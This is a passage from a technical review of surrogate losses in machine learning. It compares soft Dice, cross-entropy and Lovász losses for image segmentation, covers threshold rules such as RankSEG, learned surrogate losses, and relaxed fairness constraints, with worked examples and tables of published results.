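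Nordström and colleagues argue in both papers that the definitions usually agree closely in medical imaging, since experts mostly differ over details of the boundary. That is plausible for a bladder, but less so for a nodule that three of four experts did not mark. Marking such a nodule gives the highest Dice against the average label. But if an empty mask scores 1 when the label is also empty, leaving the nodule unmarked gives an average Dice of 0.75 over the four experts' labels, while marking it gives at most 0.25.

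The consistency proof does not cover average Dice, and *RankSEG-RMA* (Wang and Dai, 2025) describes the consistency of soft Dice as unclear. A small example shows that consistency can fail with the usual threshold of one half. Suppose the object is either a region of volume 2, with probability 0.713, or a separate region of volume 1, with probability 0.287. Marking both regions gives an average Dice of 0.7139, compared with 0.7130 for marking only the larger one. But the expected soft Dice loss is lowest when the output in the smaller region is about 0.49, so thresholding leaves that region out. This lowers average Dice by less than 0.001, and the example depends on the two regions being mutually exclusive.

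For clinical use, Bertels and colleagues suggest cross-entropy when volume matters and the uncertainty is high or unknown. In their 2021 paper, they propose checking the volumes after training with soft Dice and recalibrating the outputs if necessary.

### Why the outputs become overconfident

*Beyond scalar losses* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2026) traces the overconfidence to the gradient. A network computes a real-valued score z for each pixel and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of soft Dice with respect to z therefore includes the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), as a factor.

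A network must assign the same foreground probability p to all pixels it cannot distinguish. Let r be the share of foreground pixels in such a group. During training, the foreground pixels raise p and the background pixels lower it, and p settles where the two effects balance.

| Method | Push up per foreground pixel | Push down per background pixel | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 − p | p | p = r |
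| Soft Dice | p(1 − p)(2 − D)/S | p(1 − p)D/S | p = 0 or 1 |
| Altered gradient | (1 − p)(2 − D)/S | pD/S | between 0 and 1 |

With cross-entropy, raising p strengthens the push from the background and weakens the push from the foreground, so they balance when p equals the true share. With soft Dice, both pushes contain the factor p(1 − p), so changing p does not alter which is stronger. Unless r equals D/2, p keeps moving until it reaches 0 or 1, which is the half-of-optimum rule again.

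The same factor makes confident mistakes hard to correct. If the model gives a foreground pixel a probability of 0.001, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a pixel at 0.5. The gradient of soft Dice with respect to the pixel's logit is therefore very small, while the gradient of cross-entropy is close to its maximum magnitude.

In July 2026, Lux and colleagues proposed changing the gradient directly instead of the loss, as in the last row of the table. They keep soft Dice's weighting of foreground and background but make each pixel's gradient proportional to its error. They also multiply the gradient by a factor that shrinks it toward zero for predictions very close to 0 or 1. This factor does not affect the balance at intermediate values.

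No loss function has this gradient. For any smooth loss, the effect of one pixel's score on a second pixel's slope must equal the effect of the second pixel's score on the first pixel's slope. For two background pixels, this holds only if their probabilities are equal. Training therefore does not minimize any single quantity, and in principle it could circle around a solution. Lux and colleagues argue that the circular part is negligible and point out that the updates always push each pixel towards its correct label.

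The table also implies that the new outputs are not exactly probabilities. At the balance point, the odds p/(1 − p) equal the true odds r/(1 − r) multiplied by (2 − D)/D. In the example with average labels, the output for the uncertain region would be about 0.58, while the true probability is 0.4. This distortion is useful because p passes one half when r passes D/2, which keeps the ordinary threshold close to the Dice-optimal rule. The distortion disappears as the Dice score approaches 1.

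The next table compares plain soft Dice training with training that uses the altered gradient. The calibration error is the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It is small throughout because most pixels are background and easy to classify.

| Data | Dice score (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Masses in mammograms | 64.9 → 74.3 | 0.0058 → 0.0026 |
| Retinal vessels | 88.0 → 87.6 | 0.0162 → 0.0044 |
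| Brain metastases | 69.5 → 71.0 | 0.0009 → 0.0005 |
| Kidney tumours | 76.6 → 74.0 | 0.0033 → 0.0022 |

Calibration improved on all four datasets. The effect on Dice is less clear. The mammogram scores average the best five of 25 runs on a test set of only 22 images, and the last two rows compare each method's single best of ten runs, so changes of one to three points there could be chance. Lux and colleagues call the effect on kidney tumours negligible, although the score fell by 2.6 points. Many practitioners train on the sum of cross-entropy and soft Dice, and altering the soft Dice term gave better results. Calibration again improved on every dataset, and Dice changed by +2.6, −0.3, +0.1 and +1.0 points.

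### Estimating probabilities and deciding afterwards

One can train a model with cross-entropy, whose minimiser is the true probability, and then apply the half-of-optimum rule to produce a mask. If the model estimates each pixel's foreground probability accurately, Dice needs no special loss. The same probabilities also give the expected volume, the accuracy-optimal mask, or a more inclusive mask for a cautious doctor. Statisticians call this approach a *plug-in rule* because it plugs estimated probabilities into the formula for the best decision. In text generation, minimum Bayes risk decoding applies a similar idea to whole sentences.

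Plug-in rules have a longer history in classification. The F1 score, which people use when positive cases are rare, is the Dice formula applied to yes-or-no decisions over a whole dataset. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1.

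Lipton and colleagues also showed that a classifier that has learned nothing maximises F1 by labelling every case positive. If 2% of cases are positive and the classifier gives every case a probability of 0.02, then labelling everything positive has an F1 of 0.04/1.02, or 0.039. The optimal threshold is half of that, just below 0.02, so every case is labelled positive. They consider this behaviour undesirable, and it results from the metric, since the rule does maximise F1.

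The probabilities do not have to be accurate if labelled data are available for tuning the threshold. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that if a score ranks the cases in the same order as their true probabilities, some threshold on that score gives the best F-measure. Calibration does matter when the threshold comes from a formula.

A model that cannot fit the true probabilities can even rank examples in the wrong order. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes an artificial dataset of 100,000 examples on which the best possible F1 is 67.5%. Without tuned thresholds, the best classifier reached 58.0%. Tuning raised two kinds of support vector machine to the optimum, but logistic regression got no higher than 56.5%. The true probabilities follow curved contours that a linear score cannot reproduce, so no choice of threshold could make up for logistic regression's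 poor fit.

Unlabelled data can also help in choosing the threshold. Given a formula for the probability that a case is positive, the expected number of positives and the expected F1 at any threshold depend only on how often each kind of input occurs. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) therefore estimates the threshold from unlabelled examples. It proves that the resulting classifier learns at the best possible worst-case rate, assuming a limit on how many cases lie close to the threshold.

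### A separate threshold for each image

Segmentation benchmarks can calculate Dice once over all the pixels in a dataset, or calculate it for each image and average the scores. In the first case, a single threshold works for every image, as with F1, but large objects dominate the score, so missing small ones barely lowers it. In the second case, each image needs its own threshold. An image with a best achievable Dice of 0.9 needs a threshold of about 0.45, and one with a best achievable Dice of 0.4 needs about 0.2.

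Dai and Li (2022), in *RankSEG*, worked out the best mask for average Dice on the assumption that, given the image, the labels of different pixels are independent. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network with cross-entropy and use it to estimate each pixel's foreground probability.
2. Sort the pixels from most to least probable.
3. Calculate the expected Dice of marking the top τ pixels, for each possible τ, and choose the τ with the highest value.

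The expected Dice in the third step is the sum, over the marked pixels, of

pⱼ × E[2 / (τ + 1 + Γ)]

where Γ is the random number of other pixels that are foreground. A marked pixel contributes only if it really is foreground, which has probability pⱼ. In that case the two region sizes in the Dice formula add up to τ + 1 + Γ.

Thresholding at one half can miss the mask with the highest expected Dice, even with only two pixels. If their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, thresholding marks only the first, for an expected Dice of 0.61, while marking both gives 0.64. Dai and Li proved that training with cross-entropy, or any other surrogate that is consistent for classification, and then thresholding at one half is inconsistent for Dice. Their own method is consistent if only the true probabilities minimise the loss in its first step. The best mask for IoU also consists of the most probable pixels,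 but it can need a different τ.

The third step is slow because it involves the distribution of Γ. A direct calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of pixels, and a 512-by-512 image has 262,144 pixels. Dai and Li reduced the work by stopping the search once a larger τ could not help, by approximating the distribution of Γ with a normal curve, and by using the same distribution for every pixel. Even so, on LiTS, a collection of liver scans, choosing the masks took 16.3 seconds, longer than the 14.2 seconds it took to run the network.

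Wang and Dai's 2025 version replaces the average of the fraction with a fraction of averages. If μ is the sum of all the probabilities in the image and q is the sum of the top τ, the score becomes

2q / (τ + μ + 1)

After sorting, a running total gives this score for every τ in a single pass. The table below applies both formulas to an image with one pixel that is certainly foreground and four independent pixels that are each foreground with probability 0.4.

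| Pixels marked | Expected Dice | 2025 approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.603 | 0.435 |
| 2 | 0.614 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.631 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.579 |
| 5 | 0.662 | 0.605 |

The approximation is poor in such a tiny image, but it still gives the right mask. Its error is at most 2/(μ + τ), or 0.001 when both volumes are 1,000 pixels. Apart from the extra 1 in the denominator, the new score is the Dice of the average label, so the algorithm in effect applies the half-of-optimum rule to each image separately. The time on LiTS fell from 16.3 seconds to 0.34 seconds.

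The simpler score also extends the method to several classes. The original version could assign one pixel to two classes, which most benchmarks do not allow, and finding the best masks without overlaps is NP-hard in general. Wang and Dai first choose a mask for each class independently. They then assign each pixel that falls in more than one mask to the class whose approximate Dice it would raise the most. This does not guarantee the best overall assignment, but on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with many classes, it gave an IoU of 57.7%, compared with 57.0% when those pixels went to the most probable class.

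These methods change only the final decision, so researchers can test them on trained networks with everything else held fixed. Dai and Li compared their method with thresholding at one half, using one network design trained with cross-entropy. Their method raised average Dice from 57.5% to 59.3% on street scenes, from 64.6% to 65.4% on everyday photographs, and from 86.3% to 87.1% on images of intestinal polyps. They also report that it generally beat every fixed threshold.

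Wang and Dai tested eight networks on three collections of photographs. In all 24 cases, their method raised Dice by 0.2 to 1.6 points compared with picking the most probable class. On the liver tumours in LiTS, it gained 1.9 to 2.5 points over thresholding for four networks. The method helps most where the network is unsure, because almost any threshold gives the same mask when nearly all probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For chairs, which are often partly hidden, IoU rose from 48.1% to 50.5%, while for aeroplanes it rose only from 90.4% to 90.8%. These gains are in scores averaged over images, and Wang and Dai warn that the score over the whole dataset may fall.

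### When the probabilities are poor

Dai and Li proved that the method's shortfall in Dice is at most a constant times the total error in the estimated probabilities. In terms of cross-entropy, the bound is proportional to the square root of the excess risk, as it was for classification, and to the square root of the number of pixels.

Their polyp experiment shows what can happen otherwise. They trained some networks with the *focal loss*, a version of cross-entropy that puts less weight on pixels the network already classifies well.

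| Network | Training loss | Threshold at one half | RankSEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN8 | Cross-entropy | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| FCN8 | Focal | 78.5 | 70.3 |
| DeepLab-V3+ | Focal | 86.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepLab-V3+ | Soft Dice | 85.7 | 85.8 |

The focal loss is consistent for classification, but its minimiser is not the true probability. With the usual exponent of 2, the output that minimises the loss is about 0.25 for a pixel whose true probability is 0.05. This does no harm with a threshold of one half, but RankSEG uses the inflated value as the probability, so it probably marks too much background as foreground. RankSEG still improved the focal-loss networks on the street scenes and everyday photographs. It barely changed the soft Dice network's results, as one would expect if that network's outputs were already close to 0 or 1.

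An obvious remedy is to recalibrate the probabilities before applying the rule. Dai and Li tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one tuned constant. On the everyday photographs, it improved Dice by up to 4.6% for networks trained with cross-entropy, but tuning the constant requires extra labelled data.

RankSEG assumes that pixels are independent, which Wang and Dai list as a limitation. Recalibration cannot fix this, because even perfect probabilities for each pixel do not show which pixels vary together. In the earlier example with a single uncertain block, the block's pixels are either all foreground or all background. RankSEG would treat them as independent pixels, each with probability 0.4, and mark them all, for an average Dice of 0.600. Leaving the block out would give 0.733. A network trained with soft Dice on individual labels could learn to leave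 it out, because its loss compares the prediction with one whole label at a time.

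## Experiments that trained vision models on different losses

The best evidence on whether the choice of loss matters in practice comes from image segmentation, where researchers have trained the same network with several losses. Losses modelled on Dice or IoU usually beat cross-entropy on those metrics, but some of that advantage may come from how researchers turn probabilities into masks.

### One kind of object at a time

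Berman and colleagues compared three losses on the Pascal VOC photographs. They started from DeepLab-v2, a network already trained with cross-entropy to label 20 kinds of object and the background. For each kind of object, they fine-tuned the network to separate that object from everything else, using cross-entropy, the ordinary hinge loss or the Lovász hinge. They used the same starting weights, learning rates and number of passes through the data each time. The table gives averages over the 20 kinds of object, measured on validation images.

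| Measure | Trained on cross-entropy | Trained on hinge | Trained on Lovász hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.84 | 6.96 | 7.91 |
| Hinge loss | 7.81 | 6.95 | 7.11 |
| Lovász hinge | 8.37 | 7.45 | 5.44 |
| IoU per image (%) | 77.14 | 75.8 | 80.5 |

Each loss was lowest in the network trained on it. The Lovász hinge gave the best IoU and the worst cross-entropy, so neither measure reliably predicts the other. The network scored 78.29% before this fine-tuning, so training it further with cross-entropy or the ordinary hinge loss lowered its score. About a third of the Lovász hinge's 3.4-point lead over cross-entropy therefore comes from the drop that cross-entropy caused.

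The result points to a relaxation gap for cross-entropy, and a synthetic experiment in the same paper suggests its source. Berman and colleagues drew ten images of circles and gave each pixel a noisy brightness value averaging 1/2 inside the circle and −1/2 outside. The model had one adjustable parameter, b, and marked every pixel brighter than −b as part of the circle. Of the losses they compared, only the Lovász hinge had its minimum close to that of the Jaccard loss.

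With this kind of noise, however, the log-odds that a pixel lies inside a circle equal its brightness plus a constant, so a model trained with cross-entropy can learn the exact probabilities. It falls short of the best IoU only because it marks pixels whose probability exceeds one half, and changing that threshold would correct this without retraining.

In 2014, Sebastian Nowozin proposed a decision rule that chooses the labels with the highest expected IoU under a network's predicted probabilities. Berman and colleagues tested it on 20 random batches of real photographs. The rule lowered the IoU of a network trained with cross-entropy from 68.7% to 65.1%, while a network trained with Lovász-Softmax scored 72.5%. Berman and colleagues attribute the drop to miscalibrated probabilities. RankSEG, the later rule described in the previous section, improved most networks, so the failure may be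 specific to this network or to the approximations in Nowozin's method.

### An average of ratios is not a ratio of averages

The official Pascal VOC score pools the pixels of all the images before dividing the intersection by the union. Averaging the IoU of each image instead can rank models differently. Suppose one image has an object of 10,000 pixels, another has an object of 100 pixels, and neither of two models labels any background pixels as part of an object.

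| | Pixels found, large object | Pixels found, small object | Average IoU per image | Pooled IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9,000 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Model 2 | 8,000 | 90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Each training step uses only a few images, so an IoU-based loss can approximate the average IoU over single images or small batches, but not the IoU pooled over the whole dataset. Berman and colleagues found that training with Lovász-Softmax on such small groups generally gave a lower pooled IoU than training with cross-entropy. This is also a relaxation gap, but it comes from how the loss groups pixels, so a tighter convex surrogate would not remove it.

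Classes that are absent from an image cause most of the problem, because one wrong pixel raises their loss for that image from 0 to 1 but hardly changes the pooled score. Networks trained on per-image IoU tended to predict fewer classes and sometimes left out difficult ones that were present.

Berman and colleagues therefore averaged the loss only over the classes present in each batch. They also tried balanced sampling, which cycles through the classes when choosing training images. The table shows the pooled IoU on validation images, averaged over classes.

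| Loss | Ordinary sampling | Balanced sampling | Balanced, 50% more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 74.64 | 75.53 | 74.97 |
| Lovász-Softmax | 76.56 | 76.53 | 77.41 |

Lovász-Softmax beats cross-entropy by 1.9 points with ordinary sampling and by 1.0 with balanced sampling. On the official test set, the best Lovász-Softmax version scored 79.0%, and standard cross-entropy training scored 76.4%. But cross-entropy with balanced sampling reached 78.05%, so the new loss and the longer training together account for only about 1 point of the 2.6-point difference.

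They also fine-tuned ENet, a small and fast network, on the Cityscapes collection of street scenes. Its pooled IoU rose from 58.3% to 63.1%, while further training with the original weighted cross-entropy barely changed it. A second Cityscapes score, which gives small objects more weight, fell slightly for individual classes, from 34.4% to 34.1%, and fell from 64.0% to 61.1% for broader categories. Someone who cares about distant pedestrians might not consider the new network an improvement, so the pooled score has a specification gap.

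Objects in street scenes vary so much in size that, in one collection described by Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, the front wheel of one car covers about 600,000 pixels and another whole car covers about 1,000. They trained 15 networks on 12 datasets and found that pooled and per-image IoU ranked the networks almost identically. This is consistent with the earlier result because they compared architectures under the same training procedure, and a better architecture tends to raise both scores. On one dataset, average per-image scores of 46% to 60% hid total failures, since every network scored zero on the worst 1% of images for each class.

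### Six medical tasks

At a leading medical imaging conference in 2018, 68 of 96 papers on learned segmentation reported Dice or IoU but trained on a loss that did not target either. In *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation*, Eelbode, Bertels and colleagues (2020) tested whether this mismatch affected results. They trained each network with cross-entropy until it converged, then continued training with one of several losses. They used five-fold cross-validation, so each image was tested once. The table gives the average Dice scores.

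| Task | Images | Cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | Soft Dice | Soft Jaccard | Lovász |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 285 | 0.848 | 0.808 | 0.870 | 0.868 | 0.871 |
| Stroke (ISLES 2017) | 43 | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.357 |
| Stroke (ISLES 2018) | 94 | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 0.528 | 0.508 |
| Molars | 400 | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| Bowel polyps | 1,166 | 0.635 | 0.602 | 0.656 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
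| White-matter lesions | 60 | 0.672 | 0.492 | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.700 |

Soft Jaccard puts probabilities into the formula for IoU, and the last column shows the two-class version of Lovász-Softmax. These two losses and soft Dice beat both plain and weighted cross-entropy on every task except molars, where plain cross-entropy did equally well. Weighted cross-entropy gave foreground and background equal total weight, which helped on the stroke scans but hurt on the other tasks.

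The advantage was not limited to small objects. When Eelbode and colleagues restricted the polyp images to rectangles in which about half the pixels were polyp, soft Dice still gave significantly higher Dice scores than cross-entropy.

They explain the results with bounds on how far two metrics can differ. Since IoU equals Dice / (2 − Dice), the two scores differ by at most 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, which happens when Dice is 0.59 and IoU is 0.41. Dice is never more than twice IoU. Pixel accuracy has no useful bound of this kind. Suppose an image has a million pixels and the object covers 100 of them. A mask that covers the object and 10,000 other pixels is 99% accurate but has a Dice score of only 0.02. Weighting the two kinds of error differently would not help, because the mask includes every object pixel and only 1% of the background.

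These bounds make it plausible that training for IoU also gives good Dice scores, but they do not show that cross-entropy must do badly. They compare finished masks, whereas a network trained with cross-entropy outputs probabilities, which can be thresholded to give a mask with high Dice. Eelbode and colleagues used a threshold of one half and observed that the cross-entropy networks systematically marked too small a region. The half-of-optimum rule predicts this: if the best achievable Dice on ISLES 2017 is around 0.36, the threshold should be nearer 0.18. Eelbode and colleagues did not report results with lower thresholds, so we do not know how much of the difference would remain.

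### Why a consistent and an inconsistent loss might tie

Eelbode and colleagues found no significant differences among soft Dice, soft Jaccard and the Lovász loss, even though soft Dice is consistent for one definition of Dice, while the Lovász loss can have its minimum at an output of one half regardless of which labelling is best.

The networks showed signs of that problem. On the two stroke datasets, where the right answer is most uncertain, the Lovász networks produced values close to 0.5, but the thresholded masks looked much like those from soft Dice. If training stops short of the minimum, the outputs can be slightly above or below 0.5, and the side they fall on may still be informative.

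The experiment may also have been too small to detect the difference. On ISLES 2018, the Lovász loss scored 0.030 below soft Dice, a larger gap than the one between cross-entropy and soft Dice on brain tumours. The Lovász loss had the lowest average of the three losses on four of the six tasks. Every network also started from weights trained with cross-entropy, which may have kept the results similar.

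The form of the relaxation did make a significant difference in some cases. Soft Dice with a plain denominator beat the squared version in three of seven comparisons and was never significantly worse. The consistency theorem discussed in the previous section covers only the plain version.

The choice of loss can also matter less when networks are better trained. *Optimizing the Dice Score and Jaccard Index for Medical Image Segmentation* (Bertels, Eelbode and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported brain-tumour scores of 0.768 for cross-entropy and 0.823 for soft Dice. In the 2020 version, which used a revised network, both scores were higher and the difference had fallen from 0.055 to 0.022, so part of the apparent relaxation gap depended on how well the networks had been trained.

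### Higher Dice and the wrong volume

In their paper on volume bias, Bertels and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard network for medical segmentation, with either cross-entropy or soft Dice. The arrows in the table go from the cross-entropy result to the soft Dice result.

| Task | Dice | Mean volume error |
|---|---|---|
| Molars | 0.924 → 0.932 | +9 → −19 pixels |
| Brain tumours | 0.763 → 0.826 | −6.8 → −1.9 ml |
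| Stroke (ISLES 2017) | 0.177 → 0.343 | −2.9 → +13.4 ml |
| Stroke (ISLES 2018) | 0.454 → 0.527 | −0.9 → +5.4 ml |

In ISLES 2017, the network must predict the final extent of the damage from scans taken before treatment, so considerable uncertainty is unavoidable. Training with soft Dice nearly doubled the Dice score, but the predicted volume was on average 13.4 ml too large. A doctor who needs the volume would be worse off with the higher-scoring network, so there is a specification gap between the Dice score and the doctor's goal. Molars and brain tumours have clearer outlines, and soft Dice improved their scores without a significant volume bias.

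A weak model can create the same bias by adding uncertainty of its own, so a fitting gap can make the specification gap worse. On brain tumours, logistic regression trained with soft Dice overestimated the volume by 276 ml and a small convolutional network by 20 ml, while the U-Net underestimated it by 1.9 ml.

The near-doubling on ISLES 2017 probably overstates the effect of the loss. In the two studies that first trained every network with cross-entropy, cross-entropy scored 0.260 and 0.281 on the same collection, well above the 0.177 here. Soft Dice scored 0.331 and 0.362, close to the 0.343 here. The gain in those studies was therefore 0.07 to 0.08 rather than 0.17.

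Bertels and colleagues calculated their volume errors by adding up the predicted probabilities without thresholding them. A model trained with cross-entropy can therefore have a small volume error even when its mask is much too small. Eelbode and colleagues appear to have measured the masks instead, and they found that soft Dice was never significantly worse than cross-entropy on absolute volume error.

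### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In newer experiments, cross-entropy alone still tends to score lower on Dice than the overlap losses. *HyTver* (2025) compared eight losses for finding multiple sclerosis lesions. Cross-entropy had a Dice score of 0.624, soft Dice 0.646, and their sum 0.649. Cross-entropy did better than soft Dice on the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest error in the outline (37.8 against 45.8; lower is better). Small differences in this comparison are not very reliable, because three of the eight losses have identical results on all six metrics, which is hard to explain if each trained a separate network.

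The order among the overlap losses is much less stable:

- On heart scans, *PULSE* (2025) reports that adding a Lovász loss to soft Dice and cross-entropy raised Dice from 76.6% to 81.9%.
- On microscope images of cell nuclei, *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy* (2025) found almost no difference, with Dice scores of 0.982 for soft Dice, 0.980 for the Lovász loss and 0.988 for both together.
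- *Adaptive Distance Detection and Adaptive Instance Segmentation* (2026) reports an IoU of 0.70 with a Jaccard loss and 0.64 with a Dice loss, although the six medical tasks showed no such advantage.

The loss can matter more when the main difficulty is finding the object at all. *CRIL-U-Net* (2026) describes tests on 85 patients with focal cortical dysplasia, a subtle brain malformation that can cause epilepsy. Replacing soft Dice plus cross-entropy with a loss called FTF raised the average Dice score of a 3D U-Net from 0.085 to 0.136. Most of the gain came from finding the malformation in 36 patients instead of 24. Among patients whose malformation was found, the average rose only from 0.302 to 0.320.

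Rankings of losses on one kind of network may not hold for another. In *UnionCE*, Bouteille, Jonske and colleagues (2026) compared losses on five collections of 3D scans, using a current U-Net and a transformer. Their new loss adds a second cross-entropy term that adjusts for the size of each lesion or false alarm, so that small ones still count. Compared with soft Dice plus cross-entropy, it raised the Dice score on four of the five collections with the U-Net but lowered it on four with the transformer. For tumours in whole-body scans, for example, Dice rose from 59.3% to 61.8% with the U-Net and fell from 59.9% to 59.2% with the transformer.

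Models trained with the new loss detected separate lesions much better than those trained with soft Dice plus cross-entropy. Their F1 score for lesions, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 4.8 points higher on average. The ordinary Dice score barely reflects this improvement because large lesions dominate it. However, Bouteille and colleagues also replaced the usual threshold with an adaptive one for their own loss, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of the threshold.

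Some loss studies deliberately avoid large modern networks. *A Boundary-Metric Evaluation Protocol for Whiteboard Stroke Segmentation Under Extreme Imbalance* (2026) uses a small convolutional network to isolate the effect of the loss and leaves transformers to future work. The older finding that overlap losses beat plain cross-entropy at a threshold of 0.5 has held up reasonably well, but there is no dependable ranking of the overlap losses for current models. The most useful missing experiment would compare soft Dice with cross-entropy plus a well-chosen threshold across several modern architectures.

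### Losses that learn to imitate a metric

The losses above all come from a formula, but *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding* trains a network to imitate a metric such as edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. The network converts the predicted and correct strings into two lists of numbers and learns to make the distance between the lists equal the edit distance. A system that reads text in photographs can then train to reduce the distance between the lists.

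A surrogate that closely matches the values of the original loss can still have misleading gradients. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its gradient by up to 10. Researchers therefore usually limit the size of the surrogate's gradients.

Even the values of a learned surrogate can be unreliable. *FEDS* (Patel and Matas, 2021) found that a learned edit distance was wrong for a large fraction of the training examples. Ignoring examples where it was off by more than 0.25 reduced the total edit distance by an average of 11.2% compared with cross-entropy training. But the loss stated in the paper is the difference between the learned and true edit distances. This is zero whenever the learned distance is accurate, even if the predicted text is badly wrong, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from optimizing edit distance.

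Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, argue that a loss need not match the metric's values if it ranks outputs in the same order. They trained a network to maximise the rank correlation between its output and the metric, using random predictions and predictions from partly trained models. The table shows their image classification results, with accuracy in per cent.

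| Training loss | Rank correlation with accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.7% | 94.32 | 73.61 | 76.5 |
| Learned values, with cross-entropy | 91.7% | 94.11 | 73.88 | n/a |
| Learned order, with cross-entropy | 98.4% | 94.57 | 74.15 | 76.8 |
| Learned order alone | 98.4% | 93.82 | 73.91 | 75.9 |

Learning the order worked better than learning the values. Used alone, the learned loss did worse than cross-entropy on two of the three datasets, despite its higher correlation with accuracy. Performance rose quickly at first and then stalled or fell. Huang and colleagues suggest that training gets stuck at outputs where the learned loss is inaccurate. A correlation measured on one collection of outputs is weak evidence of how well the loss will track accuracy on the outputs that training later reaches. Even a large increase in correlation may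 not help much. For locating joints in photographs of people, the correlation rose from 47% to 86%, but the share of points placed correctly rose only from 85.0% to 86.1%.

Quarenghi and colleagues trained a network to imitate rain-patch measurements. Early in training, a model can produce maps unlike any that the imitation was trained on, and the imitation's gradients may be arbitrary for those maps. They therefore also trained the imitation on mixtures of real maps and noisy, blurred ones. In 7.8% of cases, an ordinary network predicted an impossible shape, with a perimeter too short to enclose its area. Their final design prevents this by predicting how much longer the perimeter is than that of a circle with the same area.

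To check the gradients, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until each network's imitated measurements matched those of a real storm. The ordinary network produced disjointed blobs with sharp, artificial edges, while the constrained one produced smooth, plausible rain. But only the hand-written formula improved the target score in training, as the first section described, even though it explained 14% of the variance in the number of rain patches, compared with 97% for the constrained network.

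## Relaxed requirements on behaviour: fairness and deferring to a person

Some step functions express a rule that a system must follow rather than a score that it should raise. A lender may have to approve loans at similar rates for men and women, or a diagnostic system may have to pass a scan to a radiologist whenever the radiologist is more likely to be right. These rules concern discrete decisions, so training needs a relaxation too. But a model can satisfy the relaxed rule exactly while its decisions break the original one.

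### Equal averages and unequal decisions

*Demographic parity* requires a classifier to give positive decisions to the same share of people in each group. If a score f above zero means a positive decision, the violation is the size of

P(f > 0 | group A) − P(f > 0 | group B)

A related requirement, *equality of opportunity*, applies the same comparison only to people whose correct label is positive, such as borrowers who would repay. Like accuracy, neither quantity has a useful gradient.

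The usual relaxation replaces each decision with its score, so the constraint compares the groups' mean scores. For a linear model, this constraint is convex. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) presented an early version in *Fairness Constraints* and reported that their method gave "fine-grained control on the degree of fairness".

Suppose nine people in group A have a score of 0.1 and one has −0.9, while in group B nine have −0.1 and one has 0.9. Both means are zero, so the relaxed constraint holds exactly. Yet 90% of group A and 10% of group B get a positive decision. Most of the other functions that researchers have put in place of the decision do no better on these twenty people:

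| Function | Mean in A | Mean in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decision | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| min(0, f) | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |
| max(0, 1 + f) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−f)) | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.003 |
| Steep sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−50f)) | 0.894 | 0.106 | 0.788 |

The hinge max(0, 1 + f) never lies below the step function, so it can be used to limit an error rate. But a fairness violation is a difference between two rates, and upper bounds on both rates do not limit their difference. In *SLIDE*, Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022) make the related point that the hinge's consistency as a loss does not carry over to fairness constraints.

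The linear relaxation also does not depend on the model's intercept. Adding 0.2 to every score in the example leaves group A's rate at 90% and raises group B's from 10% to 100%, but the difference in mean scores is still zero. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg prove in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020) that the intercept has no effect on the relaxation, whatever the data.

### Violations on real data

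Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets, some linear and some using a more flexible kernel, with the relaxed violation constrained to zero. The table shows violations of demographic parity between men and women on test data, averaged over ten runs. The celebrity data are labels describing photographs. SearchFair is the remedy Lohaus and colleagues propose.

| Data and model | True violation, no constraint | Relaxed violation, relaxed constraint | True violation, relaxed constraint | True violation, SearchFair |
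|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, linear | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Celebrities, flexible | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| US census, linear | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| US census, flexible | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Dutch census, flexible | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With the flexible model on the US census, the constraint cut the relaxed violation from 0.52 to 0.02, but the gap between the decision rates fell only from 21 percentage points to 20. The relaxation worked much better for linear models on both censuses. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can balance the averages by moving a few scores far from zero, like the one outlier in each group above, while leaving most decisions unchanged.

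Simple models can have outliers too. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used logistic regression in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* and found that more than 5% of people were outliers in two of three datasets. Almost all of these outliers had positive decisions.

The relaxed constraint can also rule out a fair model. On the celebrity data, SearchFair's linear model had a true violation of 0.02 but a relaxed violation of 0.42, not far below the unconstrained model's 0.51.

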